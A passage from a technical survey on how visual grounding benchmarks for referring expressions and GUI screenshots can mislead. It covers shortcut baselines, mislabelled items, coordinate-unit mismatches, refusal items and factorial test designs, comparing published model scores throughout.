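Both models had special components for relations between objects, yet removing every verb and preposition from the expressions lowered their scores by only 1.8 and 4.0 points. With no expression, CMN was right twice as often as a random choice (20.4%), and the target was among its top two choices 73.1% of the time. This is probably because RefCOCOg's builders chose only targets that shared the image with other objects of the same type. Some types of object rarely appear in groups, and 43 of the 90 categories were targets in fewer than 1% of their appearances. A model can learn to rule out these categories from the image alone.

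Cirik and colleagues then combined two simple networks. One ranked the objects without the expression, and the other used the expression only to predict the target's category. The combination placed the target in the top two 84.2% of the time, but its first choice was right only 48.8% of the time. The category and the picture usually narrowed the choice to two objects, but choosing between them required more information from the expression.

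These results come from retrained models, so they show how much a model can learn from what remains in the data. They don't show how much the original models relied on the parts removed. Testing an unchanged model on altered expressions addresses that question more directly, though the model may do badly partly because the input is unfamiliar.

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, ran a similar test on people. They shuffled the words of every expression in RefCOCOg's test set and showed each one to five online workers. For 83.7% of the items, at least three workers chose the right object. Some workers may have put the words back in order, since "red a in hat woman a" has only one sensible reading. The result therefore shows that workers could identify the object in most items without seeing the original word order, but not that they could do so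 without using grammar.

The researchers labelled these items easy and the other 1,568 hard. They then asked workers to rewrite the hard expressions, keeping most of the words, so that they described a different object in the same photograph. "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". (They named the rewritten set Ref-Adv, but it is a different dataset from the 2026 benchmark.)

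| | Easy | Hard | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| MattNet | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| CMN | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| People, on 100 items from each group | 98% | 95% | 96% |

CMN dropped 19 points on the rewritten items, which suggests that it did not use word order, even though it did almost as well on hard items as on easy ones. Part of the drop may have come from the unusual targets that rewriting sometimes produced, such as the crowd around a bus. ViLBERT, which had been pre-trained on a large collection of images and text, dropped only 1 point.

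### How Dong and colleagues built Ref-Adv

The 2026 benchmark has 5,000 expressions, averaging 11.5 words, for photographs from the public collections COCO and OpenImages. Every target has at least two distractors, including at least one hard distractor, which fits part of the expression but not all of it.

GPT-4o wrote about 4,000 of the expressions, and people wrote the rest. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o only for a description, it included too many details. So they had it pick the two most similar objects of the target's category, then list what distinguished the pair from the others and the two from each other. It combined one detail of each kind into an expression. Suppose two of five cars are beside a wall, and one of those two has an open door, as does another car elsewhere. "The car by the wall with its door open" then needs both details to identify the target.

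Ref-Adv and RefCOCO have almost the same average number of distractors (4.01 and 3.99). But Dong and colleagues report that most items in the RefCOCO datasets have only one, so a few crowded photographs must raise the average.

### Replacing, scrambling and deleting

Dong and colleagues ran three tests on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL-3-14B without retraining either model. In the first, they replaced every expression with "the one"; in the second, they shuffled the words in each expression; and in the third, they deleted one descriptor. For the deletion test, a language model listed the descriptors in each expression, then rewrote it without one of them, chosen at random. Answers were scored as correct using an IoU threshold of 0.5.

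| Model | Dataset | Original | "The one" | Scrambled | One descriptor deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | RefCOCO | 92.7% | 35.1% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| | RefCOCO+ | 88.9% | 39.4% | 78.2% | 83.6% |
| | RefCOCOg | 89.9% | 38.3% | 75.3% | 85.3% |
| | Ref-Adv | 58.3% | 21.4% | 41.5% | 51.9% |
| InternVL-3-14B | RefCOCO | 92.0% | 35.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| | RefCOCO+ | 87.6% | 38.0% | 81.0% | 82.4% |
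| | RefCOCOg | 88.5% | 38.2% | 74.9% | 83.8% |
| | Ref-Adv | 52.3% | 22.8% | 38.6% | 45.2% |

On the RefCOCO datasets, both models found more than a third of the targets when the expression was only "the one". Dong and colleagues regard this as a test of bias, meaning patterns a model may have learned from training data with the same origin as the benchmark. The lower scores on Ref-Adv suggest less bias, but its targets may also be harder to guess. A random choice is right 50% of the time with one distractor and at most 33% with two or more. Ref-Adv also includes smaller objects, which a model is less likely to choose without a description.

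The other two tests look different depending on whether we measure the drop in points or as a share of the original score.

| Model | Dataset | Drop from scrambling | Share of original score | Drop from deletion | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | RefCOCO | 9.9 points | 11% | 4.7 points | 5% |
| | RefCOCO+ | 10.7 points | 12% | 5.3 points | 6% |
| | RefCOCOg | 14.6 points | 16% | 4.6 points | 5% |
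| | Ref-Adv | 16.8 points | 29% | 6.4 points | 11% |
| InternVL-3-14B | RefCOCO | 7.3 points | 8% | 4.9 points | 5% |
| | RefCOCO+ | 6.6 points | 8% | 5.2 points | 6% |
| | RefCOCOg | 13.6 points | 15% | 4.7 points | 5% |
| | Ref-Adv | 13.7 points | 26% | 7.1 points | 14% |

Scrambling word order lowered InternVL-3-14B's score by almost exactly as many points on RefCOCOg as on Ref-Adv. The loss on Ref-Adv was a much larger share of the original score, because the model had fewer correct answers to lose. The share is a better measure of how far a model's successes depended on word order. Neither the share nor the drop in points accounts for expression length, and a long expression has more possible orders than a short one. This may partly explain why scrambling hurt performance more on RefCOCOg and Ref-Adv than on RefCOCO, where expressions average fewer than four words.

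The deletion results are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv has far fewer grounding shortcuts than the other datasets, but its drops are only about 1 to 2.5 points larger. If an expression contains only the details needed to identify one object, deleting a detail leaves at least two objects that fit, and even a perfect reader can then be right only about half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 51.9% after the deletion, close to that limit. Its drop may have been small because it had rarely managed to use the deleted details, or because many of them were redundant. An evaluator could check for redundancy by showing people the shortened expressions and asking how many objects fit.

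The 88.0% on RefCOCO is also surprising. Deleting "on left" from "giraffe on left" leaves "giraffe", which could mean any giraffe in the picture. Many of the expressions probably had no descriptor to delete, or still had enough detail afterwards to identify the object. Dong and colleagues do not report how many expressions the deletion changed.

### Adjusting for what the model could guess

An evaluator can use the score with "the one" to estimate how often the model really used the expression. Suppose that the model understands a share u of the expressions and always finds the target for those. For the others, it does as well as it did with "the one". If A is its ordinary accuracy and b is its accuracy with "the one", then:

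A = u + (1 − u) × b, so u = (A − b) / (1 − b)

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, in percentages, this gives:

- RefCOCO: (92.7 − 35.1) / (100 − 35.1) = 89%
- Ref-Adv: (58.3 − 21.4) / (100 − 21.4) = 47%

The adjustment barely changes the RefCOCO score but lowers the Ref-Adv score by 11 points, so the gap grows from 34 points to 42. High scores on RefCOCO therefore can't come mainly from guessing without the expression.

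The calculation assumes that a model either understands an expression completely or gets nothing from it. But a model that understands only "car" can ignore everything except the cars, and will guess better than it would from "the one". If the model scored 40% on Ref-Adv when given only the noun, for example, the same formula would give (58.3 − 40) / (100 − 40), or about 30%. That would estimate how often the model used more than the noun, so it makes sense to run both baselines.

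The two scores must also come from the same kind of run. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.3% when it reasoned step by step before answering and 54.1% when it did not. Dong and colleagues do not specify whether it reasoned this way in the run with "the one". If the ordinary score is 54.1%, the adjusted figure falls from 47% to 42%.

An evaluator with results for each item can count how often the model was right with the expression and wrong without it. The published totals limit that count to between 57.6% and 64.9% of the items on RefCOCO, and between 36.9% and 58.3% on Ref-Adv.

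The same baseline works for computer screens. An evaluator could replace every ScreenSpot instruction with "click the correct element" and see how often the model still succeeds. A screen usually has many elements, so the score should be low. But ScreenSpot's annotators chose elements that people often click, and a model might beat chance by favouring search boxes and large buttons.

### How far to trust Ref-Adv

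GPT-4o wrote most of Ref-Adv's expressions and also has the highest score in the main results, 63.7%. It may score better on expressions it wrote, because the phrasing is familiar or because they mention details it readily detects. It also only had to choose a numbered object, because Dong and colleagues judged it poor at drawing boxes and used a segmentation model to outline and number the objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the runner-up with 59.4%, drew its own boxes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same numbered marks as GPT-4o and scored 45.2%, so the marks alone do not guarantee a high score.

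An evaluator could check for an advantage from authorship by scoring GPT-4o separately on the expressions that people wrote. The public files allow this for part of the benchmark, because the *Ref-Adv* code repository (2026) labels human-written items.

Three annotators checked every machine-written expression. Dong and colleagues kept an expression only if all three judged it correct and unambiguous and confirmed that the photograph contained a hard distractor. Only 18.7% passed. That low rate reflects the strict check as well as GPT-4o's mistakes, since a good expression would fail if the photograph had no hard distractor. The annotators first looked for the object themselves, but they saw the correct box before making their final decision. This made the check more lenient, since an ambiguous expression could have passed if the intended answer seemed reasonable once they had seen it.

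Human scores give some idea of how many difficult or faulty items remain. Northeastern University's *Ref-Adv* (2026), the benchmark's project page, lists two results for human experts on a random subset, 90.3% ("High") and 80.6% ("Medium"). Even a model that understood the expressions perfectly would probably score below 100%. Using 90.3% as the maximum in the adjustment raises the figure for Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 47% to 54%.

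### Newer models on the public subset

Dong and colleagues released 1,142 of the items as Ref-Adv-s. In *FORUM*, Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on this subset. The table combines their results with published scores for other models, again at an IoU of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy on Ref-Adv-s |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.1% |
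| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0% |
| FORUM (three models combined) | 69.8% |

These are all open-weight models, so the table doesn't show how well the leading closed models do. Scores on the subset also aren't interchangeable with scores on the full benchmark. About 40% of the subset's expressions contain a negation, compared with 21% of the full set, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 39.3% on the subset but 49.3% on the full set.

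FORUM takes a box from each of three models from different developers, finds the region that most of them agree on, and returns one of their boxes. It failed on 30% of the items. In 72% of those failures, or about 22% of all items, none of the three models had found the target. Based on their individual scores, all three would miss the same item only about 6% of the time if their errors were unrelated. Some items must therefore be hard for all three models, perhaps because of a convincing distractor or a faulty expression. Showing these items to people would help to distinguish between these two causes.

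Sato and colleagues report scores only for the original expressions. The rise from 54% to 68% might come from better use of the expressions, but more accurate boxes or better guesses could also contribute. Testing the newer models with "the one" in place of the original expressions would show whether their guesses have improved.

### Distractors, target size and relations

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RefBench-PRO*, looked at which features of an item make it hard. Their benchmark has 6,000 expressions for high-resolution photographs, and 1,000 of those expressions fit nothing in the picture. They grouped part of the benchmark by difficulty in three ways and compared representative models on the easiest and hardest groups. Average accuracy fell by 20.8 points as the number of distractors rose and by 25.6 points as the target became smaller. It fell by 10.9 points as the expression mentioned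 more intermediate objects, as in "the cup beside the lamp on the desk". (Gao and colleagues write these drops as percentages, but appear to mean points.)

The effect of size comes partly from the scoring. RefBench-PRO averages accuracy over nine IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9. If a model draws a box of the right size but 4 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 0.92 for a target 100 pixels wide and 0.67 for one 20 pixels wide. The first answer counts as correct at all nine thresholds and the second at only four, although the model found the right object both times. The groups may also overlap, since photographs with many distractors probably contain smaller objects. To isolate the effect of distractors, an evaluator should compare targets of similar size.

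RefBench-PRO does separate models that score almost the same on RefCOCO. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, averaged 86.6% on the three RefCOCO datasets, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 86.7%. On the RefBench-PRO expressions that have a target, Grounding DINO scored 37.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.6%. Grounding DINO proposed the benchmark's boxes, which should have helped it. But the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the expressions, so the smaller Qwen model may have had an advantage with the wording.

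### Expressions that fit nothing

When an expression fits nothing in the picture, the right answer is to draw no box. On the 1,000 such expressions in RefBench-PRO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew no box for only 3.1%, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B for 15.8%. Some of these failures may come from the instruction to locate something. When Gao and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B a yes-or-no question about whether the object was present, it was right 64.2% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

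In *KnowDR-REC*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models were following the text. Their expressions identify people in photographs through facts about them, such as a role at a particular event. The researchers changed one fact in each expression so that it no longer fitted anyone in the picture, then checked whether models still chose the original person.

| Model | Found the person from the correct expression | Chose the same person after the change |
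|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 64.6% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 1.0% |

Jin and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models had memorised shortcuts. This is plausible, because the photographs came from Wikipedia and may have been in the training data. But an expression with one wrong date still contains other clues to the original person, so a model may choose that person as the closest match, even if it doesn't always give an answer. The photographs also came from searches for that person's name, so he or she may be the most prominent figure. Replacing the expression with "the one" would help to measure the effect of prominence. If the model still chose the same person about 60% of the time, the remaining clues in the altered expression would explain little of the result.

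## Checking images, labels and answer formats

A model can understand an expression and still be marked wrong because the target's annotators drew boxes differently from those in its training data, or because the evaluator misread its coordinates. Dataset style can also raise a score, for example if the source and target photographs come from the same website and the model has learned what such photographs usually contain. Evaluators therefore have to check the images, labels and answer format as well as the wording before attributing a transfer score to grounding.

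### Telling which dataset an image came from

After Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that a classifier could often tell which dataset an image came from, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether these are harder to tell apart. They trained a neural network on a million images from each of three datasets, YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the web. The network identified the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

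The result also held for other collections. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six, and accuracy stayed above 62%. As a control, they split YFCC at random into three parts and repeated the test. The network could memorise a small training set, but it did no better than chance on new images.

They also trained and tested the network on damaged images, to see whether it relied on traces too faint for people to notice, such as those left by file compression. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than such traces.

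Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that classifiers tell the datasets apart mostly by image size. Typical image sizes differ between the datasets, and resizing an image to fit a network leaves traces that depend on its original size. When they gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When they shrank every real image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images.

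That 47% probably understates the differences in content, because one dataset can have more landscapes and fewer products than another without the two forming separate groups. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%, although those features may retain some traces of image size. Liu and He's result with 32-pixel images also suggests that content matters, since shrinking images that much would remove most marks of the original resizing.

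Liu and He's other experiment is more relevant to "diverse" training data. They trained a separate model on each of six collections to recognise altered versions of the same image, and measured its loss (lower is better) on all six. The model trained on a given collection always did better on it than the other models did. On LAION, the LAION model had a loss of 1.78 and the DataComp model 1.80, but the YFCC model had 2.76. LAION and DataComp both draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. YFCC was not a good substitute despite having 100 million images. A model trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss but did not come first on any collection. An evaluator should therefore ask where a model's training images came from, because a large number of images doesn't guarantee variety.

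An evaluator can train a classifier to tell source images from target images, then convert all the images to the same size and compression and train it again. If its accuracy falls sharply, much of the difference it detected came from size and compression. That difference may be irrelevant to grounding, so the evaluator should also run the grounding model on the original and the converted target images. If the grounding model's score barely changes, differences in size and compression do not explain its poor performance.

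### Wrong labels in the RefCOCO datasets

Before building Ref-L4, Chen, Wei and colleagues checked the validation and test sets of the three RefCOCO datasets by hand. They flagged items with typos, expressions that did not match the target, or badly drawn boxes. They removed these items and rescored four models, one of them in two versions. Every score rose, by 1.6 to 3.1 points. The table shows the results for CogVLM-Grounding, the most accurate of the models. The last column gives its accuracy on the flagged items, calculated from the other figures.

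| Dataset | Items flagged | All items | Flagged items removed | Flagged items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 3,054 of 21,586 (14%) | 92.44% | 94.58% | 79% |
| RefCOCO+ | 5,201 of 21,373 (24%) | 88.55% | 91.43% | 80% |
| RefCOCOg | 675 of 14,498 (5%) | 90.67% | 92.36% | 56% |

Removing 24% of the RefCOCO+ test set raises CogVLM-Grounding's score by just under 3 points, because the model was marked right on 80% of the flagged items, compared with 91% of the rest. As with CLIP's overlapping images, the change is the share of items removed multiplied by the gap in accuracy between those items and the rest, here 0.24 × (91 − 80). A typo such as "right teddy bea" leaves the description clear, and an inaccurate box can still overlap the model's answer by more than half. RefCOCOg has far fewer flagged items, but their faults seem more serious, since the model was right on only 56% of them.

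Wrong labels matter more when we look only at a strong model's errors. The flagged items account for about 38% of CogVLM-Grounding's errors on RefCOCO and 43% on RefCOCO+. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar share for ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, where 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors are on images flagged as mislabelled. Among models this accurate, a lead of a point or two may depend on which one happens to agree with the faulty labels.

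That agreement can come from training rather than luck. A model trained on other work by the same annotators can learn their habits, such as leaving the bicycle out of the box for "the man on the bicycle", and then get credit for reproducing them. One-off mistakes don't give a model this advantage because they have no pattern to learn.

Chen, Wei and colleagues' scores for OFA-L, a general image-and-text model, allow a rough test. They evaluated the model with and without fine-tuning on each dataset. On RefCOCO, the fine-tuned version led by 4.1 points on the clean items and, by the same calculation as before, by 8.4 on the flagged ones. A better model often has a larger lead on harder items, so the wider gap isn't clear evidence that the flagged items reward learned habits. The fine-tuned version's odds of a correct answer were 1.6 times the other version's on clean items and about the same,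 1.5 times, on flagged ones. Whatever the reason, the flagged items added 0.6 points to the fine-tuned version's overall lead.

A more direct check is to correct the wrong boxes instead of deleting the items, and count how often each model returns the old, wrong box. If the fine-tuned model returns the old box much more often than the other model does, it has probably learned the annotators' habits. The people who correct the boxes should not see any model's answers, or they may regard every item a favoured model missed as faulty.

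### Corrections to ScreenSpot and other screen datasets

GUI grounding benchmarks have had similar problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *OS-ATLAS* that some ScreenSpot instructions were misspelt or referred to elements that were not on the screen, and that some bounding boxes were wrong. They released a corrected version, ScreenSpot-v2, with the same number of items. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrections affected 11.3% of the items.

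*How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists published scores on ScreenSpot and the corrected ScreenSpot-v2 for eleven models trained for GUI grounding. Nine did better on the corrected version, eight of them by between 0.3 and 2.2 points. SeeClick and OS-Atlas-4B did slightly worse. Some models also changed order. For example, UI-R1-E-3B was ahead of UI-TARS-72B by 0.8 points on ScreenSpot and behind it by 0.8 on ScreenSpot-v2. Some of these small differences may come from separate runs with different settings. An evaluator can avoid this by saving each model's clicks and scoring the same click against the old and new boxes wherever only the box changed.

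ScreenSpot-v2 still has faults. In a blind audit reported in *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) judged 10.8% of ScreenSpot-v2's items inaccurate, compared with 14.2% for OSWorld-G and 4.6% for ScreenSpot-Pro. Most of the faults in ScreenSpot-v2 were boxes much too large or too small. These faults are compatible with leading models' scores of about 95%, since a click in the middle of a button usually falls inside a badly drawn box too. The auditors were introducing their own benchmark, where they found errors in only 2.6% of items, so an independent repeat of the audit would be useful.

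In *AgentStudio*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to repair instructions on a larger scale. Their GroundUI dataset has 18,026 items, nearly all from the test sets of existing benchmarks, including ScreenSpot. Many of the original instructions had been generated automatically from an app's internal labels, and some made no sense to a human reader. To replace the problematic ones, they marked the correct action on the screenshot and asked GPT-4o to describe the element there. They acknowledge that some of the new instructions may still be wrong.

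Rewriting instructions also changes their style. GPT-4o had access to the answer, so it may describe an element's appearance in more detail than a user would. If a model then scores higher, the cause might be fewer faulty instructions or easier wording. To separate these, an evaluator can have GPT-4o rewrite a sample of instructions that were already clear and score the model on both versions. Any gain on this sample comes from the new style, because there were no faults to repair.

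### Clicks outside the box that do the right thing

A benchmark can mark a correct click as wrong even when the annotated box is accurate. For example, a web page may link to a product from both its picture and its title, but the benchmark accepts clicks on only one. Yuan and colleagues proposed counting a click as correct if it has the same effect as clicking the annotated target.

Three strong models were tested on working copies of two web applications, a code-hosting site called Gitea and an online shop called Oscar. A program carried out each predicted click in a browser and compared the result with that of clicking the target. About a fifth of the clicks that fell outside the target's box on Gitea had the intended effect, and about a third on Oscar. Counting these clicks as correct raised every model's accuracy by roughly 2 points. On Oscar, it also moved GTA1-7B from 0.17 points behind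 Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.26 points ahead.

ScreenSpot-v2 contains only still screenshots, so the researchers judged a sample of rejected clicks by eye, without knowing which model had made them. They found that 6.4% of these clicks were right overall, with 14.4% right on web pages and about 1% on mobile and desktop screens. They estimate that the usual scoring lowers a model's score by between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Errors of this size can matter, because across 29 recent papers the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was 1.15 points.

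This problem is quick to check. A model that scores 95% on ScreenSpot-v2's 1,272 items misses about 64, which one person can review in an afternoon. To compare two models fairly, the reviewer should judge the misses of both without knowing which model made each one.

### Tight and loose boxes

Annotators also differ in how closely they draw a box around an object. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a careful relabelling of 97 street scenes from KITTI. The relabelling changed 494 boxes, but 525 of the 566 original boxes overlapped a corrected box with an IoU above 0.5. Most of these corrections would therefore make little difference to a score at the usual threshold.

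Like a shifted box, a box with an extra margin is more likely to be marked wrong when the object is small or the threshold is strict. Suppose a model learned to leave a margin of 15 pixels on every side, and the target dataset's boxes have none. For an object 100 pixels square, the model's box is 130 pixels square and the IoU is 10,000 / 16,900, or 0.59, which is correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.75. For an object 30 pixels square, the model's box is 60 pixels square and the IoU is 900 / 3,600, or 0.25, which is wrong at both thresholds.

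Converting between formats can also introduce errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues score segmentation models by drawing the tightest box that contains all the marked pixels, so one stray pixel can make the box much too large. If a model perfectly marks a square 100 pixels wide but also marks a single pixel 110 pixels to the right of it, the box becomes more than twice as wide as it should be and the IoU falls below 0.5. Comparing scores with and without removing small isolated patches before the conversion shows how much those patches affect the results.

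An evaluator can detect a mismatch in margins by dividing the area of each predicted box by the area of the true one, using only answers that picked out the right object. If the typical ratio is 1.0 on the source and 1.4 on the target, the model is probably applying the source's margin convention. The evaluator can then shrink every predicted box by a fixed factor and rescore. The factor should come from a few items left out of the final score, because otherwise the adjustment is a form of training on the test.

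### Coordinates on the wrong scale

A model that answers with a point has to give it in the units that the evaluation uses. In GroundUI, models must give coordinates from 0 to 1, which the scoring program multiplies by the width and height of the screenshot. In one example, the model was told to click "Discounts" on a cinema's website and answered (0.85, 0.07). On the 1,440 by 900 pixel screenshot, that put the click at (1224, 63), outside the correct box, which ran from 1,064 to 1,148 pixels across and from 99 to 140 pixels down.

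Some models give coordinates from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the screen. On that scale, the same point is (850, 70). An evaluator who read those numbers as pixels would place the click 374 pixels too far to the left. The same mistake would cause most of the model's correct answers to be marked wrong, and the low score would make it look as if the model couldn't find things on the screen.

This may have happened when Li, Shao and colleagues tested Gemini-3.1-Pro on ScreenSpot-v2. The model scored 11.72% when they asked for pixel coordinates, and 95.20% when they laid a numbered grid over the screenshot and had it pick cells, first on the whole screen and then on a magnified part of it. They conclude that such models can locate things well but have trouble expressing the locations as coordinates.

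A mismatch of units would produce much the same pattern. The researchers also drew a grid on the screenshot and a scale in pixels along its edges. This raised Gemini-2.5-Flash from 5.66% to 56.37%, as we would expect if it had been using other units, although a visible scale could also help a model that was using the right ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro improved only to 21.88%, so units may not fully explain the pattern. That model's two main scores also seem to come from different numbers of items. The percentages fit 15 correct answers out of 128 for pixel coordinates and 1,211 out of 1,272 for the grid. A subset might be easier or harder than the full set, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 83 points.

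An evaluator can settle the question without running the model again. If W and H are the width and height of the screenshot in pixels, the conversion from a 0-to-1,000 scale is:

x_pixels = x × W / 1000, y_pixels = y × H / 1000

If the converted answers score far higher than the originals, the model was using that scale. Plotting predicted against true positions, separately for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, also reveals other mistakes. The points in each plot should lie around a line with a slope of 1. A different slope suggests the wrong units, or coordinates measured on a resized copy of the screenshot. If neither plot shows a line, the model may be giving the vertical coordinate first.

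### Instructions with no target

Some screen instructions have no target, just as some expressions match nothing in a photograph. For example, a model may be told to open Firefox when there is no Firefox icon. OSWorld-G has 54 such items out of 564, so a model that always clicks somewhere can score at most 510/564, or 90.4%.

Eight of the 13 models that Xie, Deng and colleagues list scored zero on these items. The table shows five of the 13 models. The last column gives the overall score without the 54 refusal items.

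| Model | Overall | Refusal items | Items with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL | 62.9% | 18.5% | 67.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 57.1% | 0.0% | 63.1% |
| JEDI-7B | 54.1% | 7.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 46.5% | 0.0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45.2% | 38.9% | 45.9% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro appears to be almost as good overall as Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It scores 5.5 points lower on items that have a target, but makes up most of the difference by refusing more often when it should. Qwen2.5-VL-32B might be preferable for work under close supervision, but Gemini-2.5-Pro's refusals may matter more if a wrong click could delete a file.

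JEDI's training data includes more than 2.6 million refusal examples, yet JEDI-7B refused on only 4 of the 54 items. Xie, Deng and colleagues made those examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. A model can learn to detect such obvious mismatches without learning to detect that one icon is missing from an otherwise suitable screen.

The prompt also needs to allow refusal and specify its format. Zhou and colleagues tell every model to answer [-1, -1] if the task is infeasible. Their benchmark has 6,166 items, 900 of which require refusal, so a model that never refuses can score at most 85.4%. They report that most models trained for GUI grounding did poorly on the refusal items even with the instruction, and attribute this to overfitting. That explanation is plausible if nearly every training example ended with a click.

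The check is to report scores on refusal items and on items with a target separately, along with how often the model refuses when there is a target. That last figure is needed because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the refusal items, although it would score only 9.6% on OSWorld-G overall.

### Very large screenshots

ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots often exceed 4K resolution (3,840 by 2,160 pixels). Most models shrink an image this large before processing it. Xie, Deng and colleagues, for example, limit their models' input to about the number of pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. This halves the width and height of a 4K screenshot, so an icon 24 pixels wide becomes 12 pixels wide. The model may then fail to recognise an icon that it would recognise at full size.

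Xie, Deng and colleagues object that such resolutions are rare in ordinary computing and make the benchmark artificially hard. Their own OSWorld-G uses screens of 720 and 1,080 lines. Whether the objection holds depends on what the benchmark is used to test. High resolution is part of the job if a model has to operate design software on a 4K monitor, but it confounds a test of whether the model can cope with unfamiliar software, because a low score could come from either the software or the shrinking of the image.

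Li, Shao and colleagues mainly blame the shrinking. With their grid method, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 95.2% on ScreenSpot-v2 but 47.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Scores also vary widely within ScreenSpot-Pro. Qwen2.5-VL-32B found 67.4% of the targets in office programs but 32.6% in computer-aided design programs, and 63.2% of text elements but 22.5% of icons. Large screenshots alone don't explain these differences, although smaller targets might. The model's training data probably included more of office programs and their menus than of the specialised symbols in engineering software.

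AgentStudio's results have the same problem. SeeClick scored 73.7% on GroundUI's mobile screens and 44.3% on its desktop screens. Zheng and colleagues attribute models' generally higher scores on mobile to lower resolution, and also found that models tend to miss smaller elements. Mobile apps also have simpler layouts, so comparing platforms cannot isolate the effect of resolution.

Many systems process large screenshots in two passes. In Ma, Zhao and colleagues' *Trifuse* (2026), the model first finds a likely region on the shrunken screenshot, then processes that part of the original at a higher resolution. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) compares four search methods of this general kind with the same model, OS-Atlas-7B, so differences in their scores reflect the search method rather than the model's basic ability.

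Zooming in isn't a clean test of resolution, however, because it also removes most of the other elements that the model could have clicked by mistake. An evaluator can keep those elements constant by cropping the screenshot around each target, with the target at a random position in the crop, and making two versions. The first stays at full resolution. The second is shrunk as much as the model would have shrunk the whole screenshot, then enlarged to its original size, so the two differ only in fine detail. If the model does much better on the first, lost detail explains part of its low benchmark score. If it does badly on both, the software and the instructions are more likely causes.

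## Separating the effect of wording from the effect of the domain

UI-TARS-7B, a model trained to operate computers from screenshots, finds 91.6% of the targets in ScreenSpot-v2 but only 17.6% of those in UI-Vision, according to the scores that Xie, Deng and colleagues list. UI-Vision's screens come from different programs than ScreenSpot-v2's and average 71 labelled elements each. More than a third of its instructions also describe the target by its position instead of naming it. Unfamiliar software, crowded screens and unfamiliar wording could each explain much of the 74-point drop, and comparing the two scores doesn't separate their effects.

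### Why two scores are not enough

Suppose two datasets differ only in their wording and their screens. The two wordings and two sets of screens can be combined in four ways, but comparing the whole datasets gives scores for only two of them.

| | Source screens | Target screens |
|---|---|---|
| Source wording | Known | Missing |
| Target wording | Missing | Known |

An evaluator could have people write instructions for the target's screens in the source's style, and for the source's screens in the target's style. If the model does well on the target's screens with source-style instructions, the screens are probably not the main problem.

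The comparison is more precise when the items stay the same too. In a one-factor design, the evaluator changes one thing about each item, such as the wording of its instruction, and leaves the rest alone. A two-by-two design changes two things, first separately and then together. Let A(w, s) be the accuracy with wording w on screen version s, where 0 is the original and 1 is the changed version. Then:

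- wording effect = A(0, 0) − A(1, 0)
- screen effect = A(0, 0) − A(0, 1)
- interaction = [A(0, 0) − A(1, 1)] − wording effect − screen effect

The interaction is the part of the total drop that appears only when both changes happen at once, so one-factor tests cannot detect it.

### Eight versions of the same web task

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from 390 steps in Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on archived web pages. They opened each page in a browser and took screenshots of four versions of it.

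| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Original | Nothing |
| Style | The look of the elements and the order of the buttons |
| Zoom | The page shrinks to 70% of its normal size |
| Small text | Text shrinks to 80% of its size, with a lower limit |

For each version, a program generated two instructions from templates. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction gives the target's position relative to a nearby element, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The researchers reviewed every step by hand and kept it only if all four versions had a correct box, a reasonably realistic page and an unambiguous instruction.

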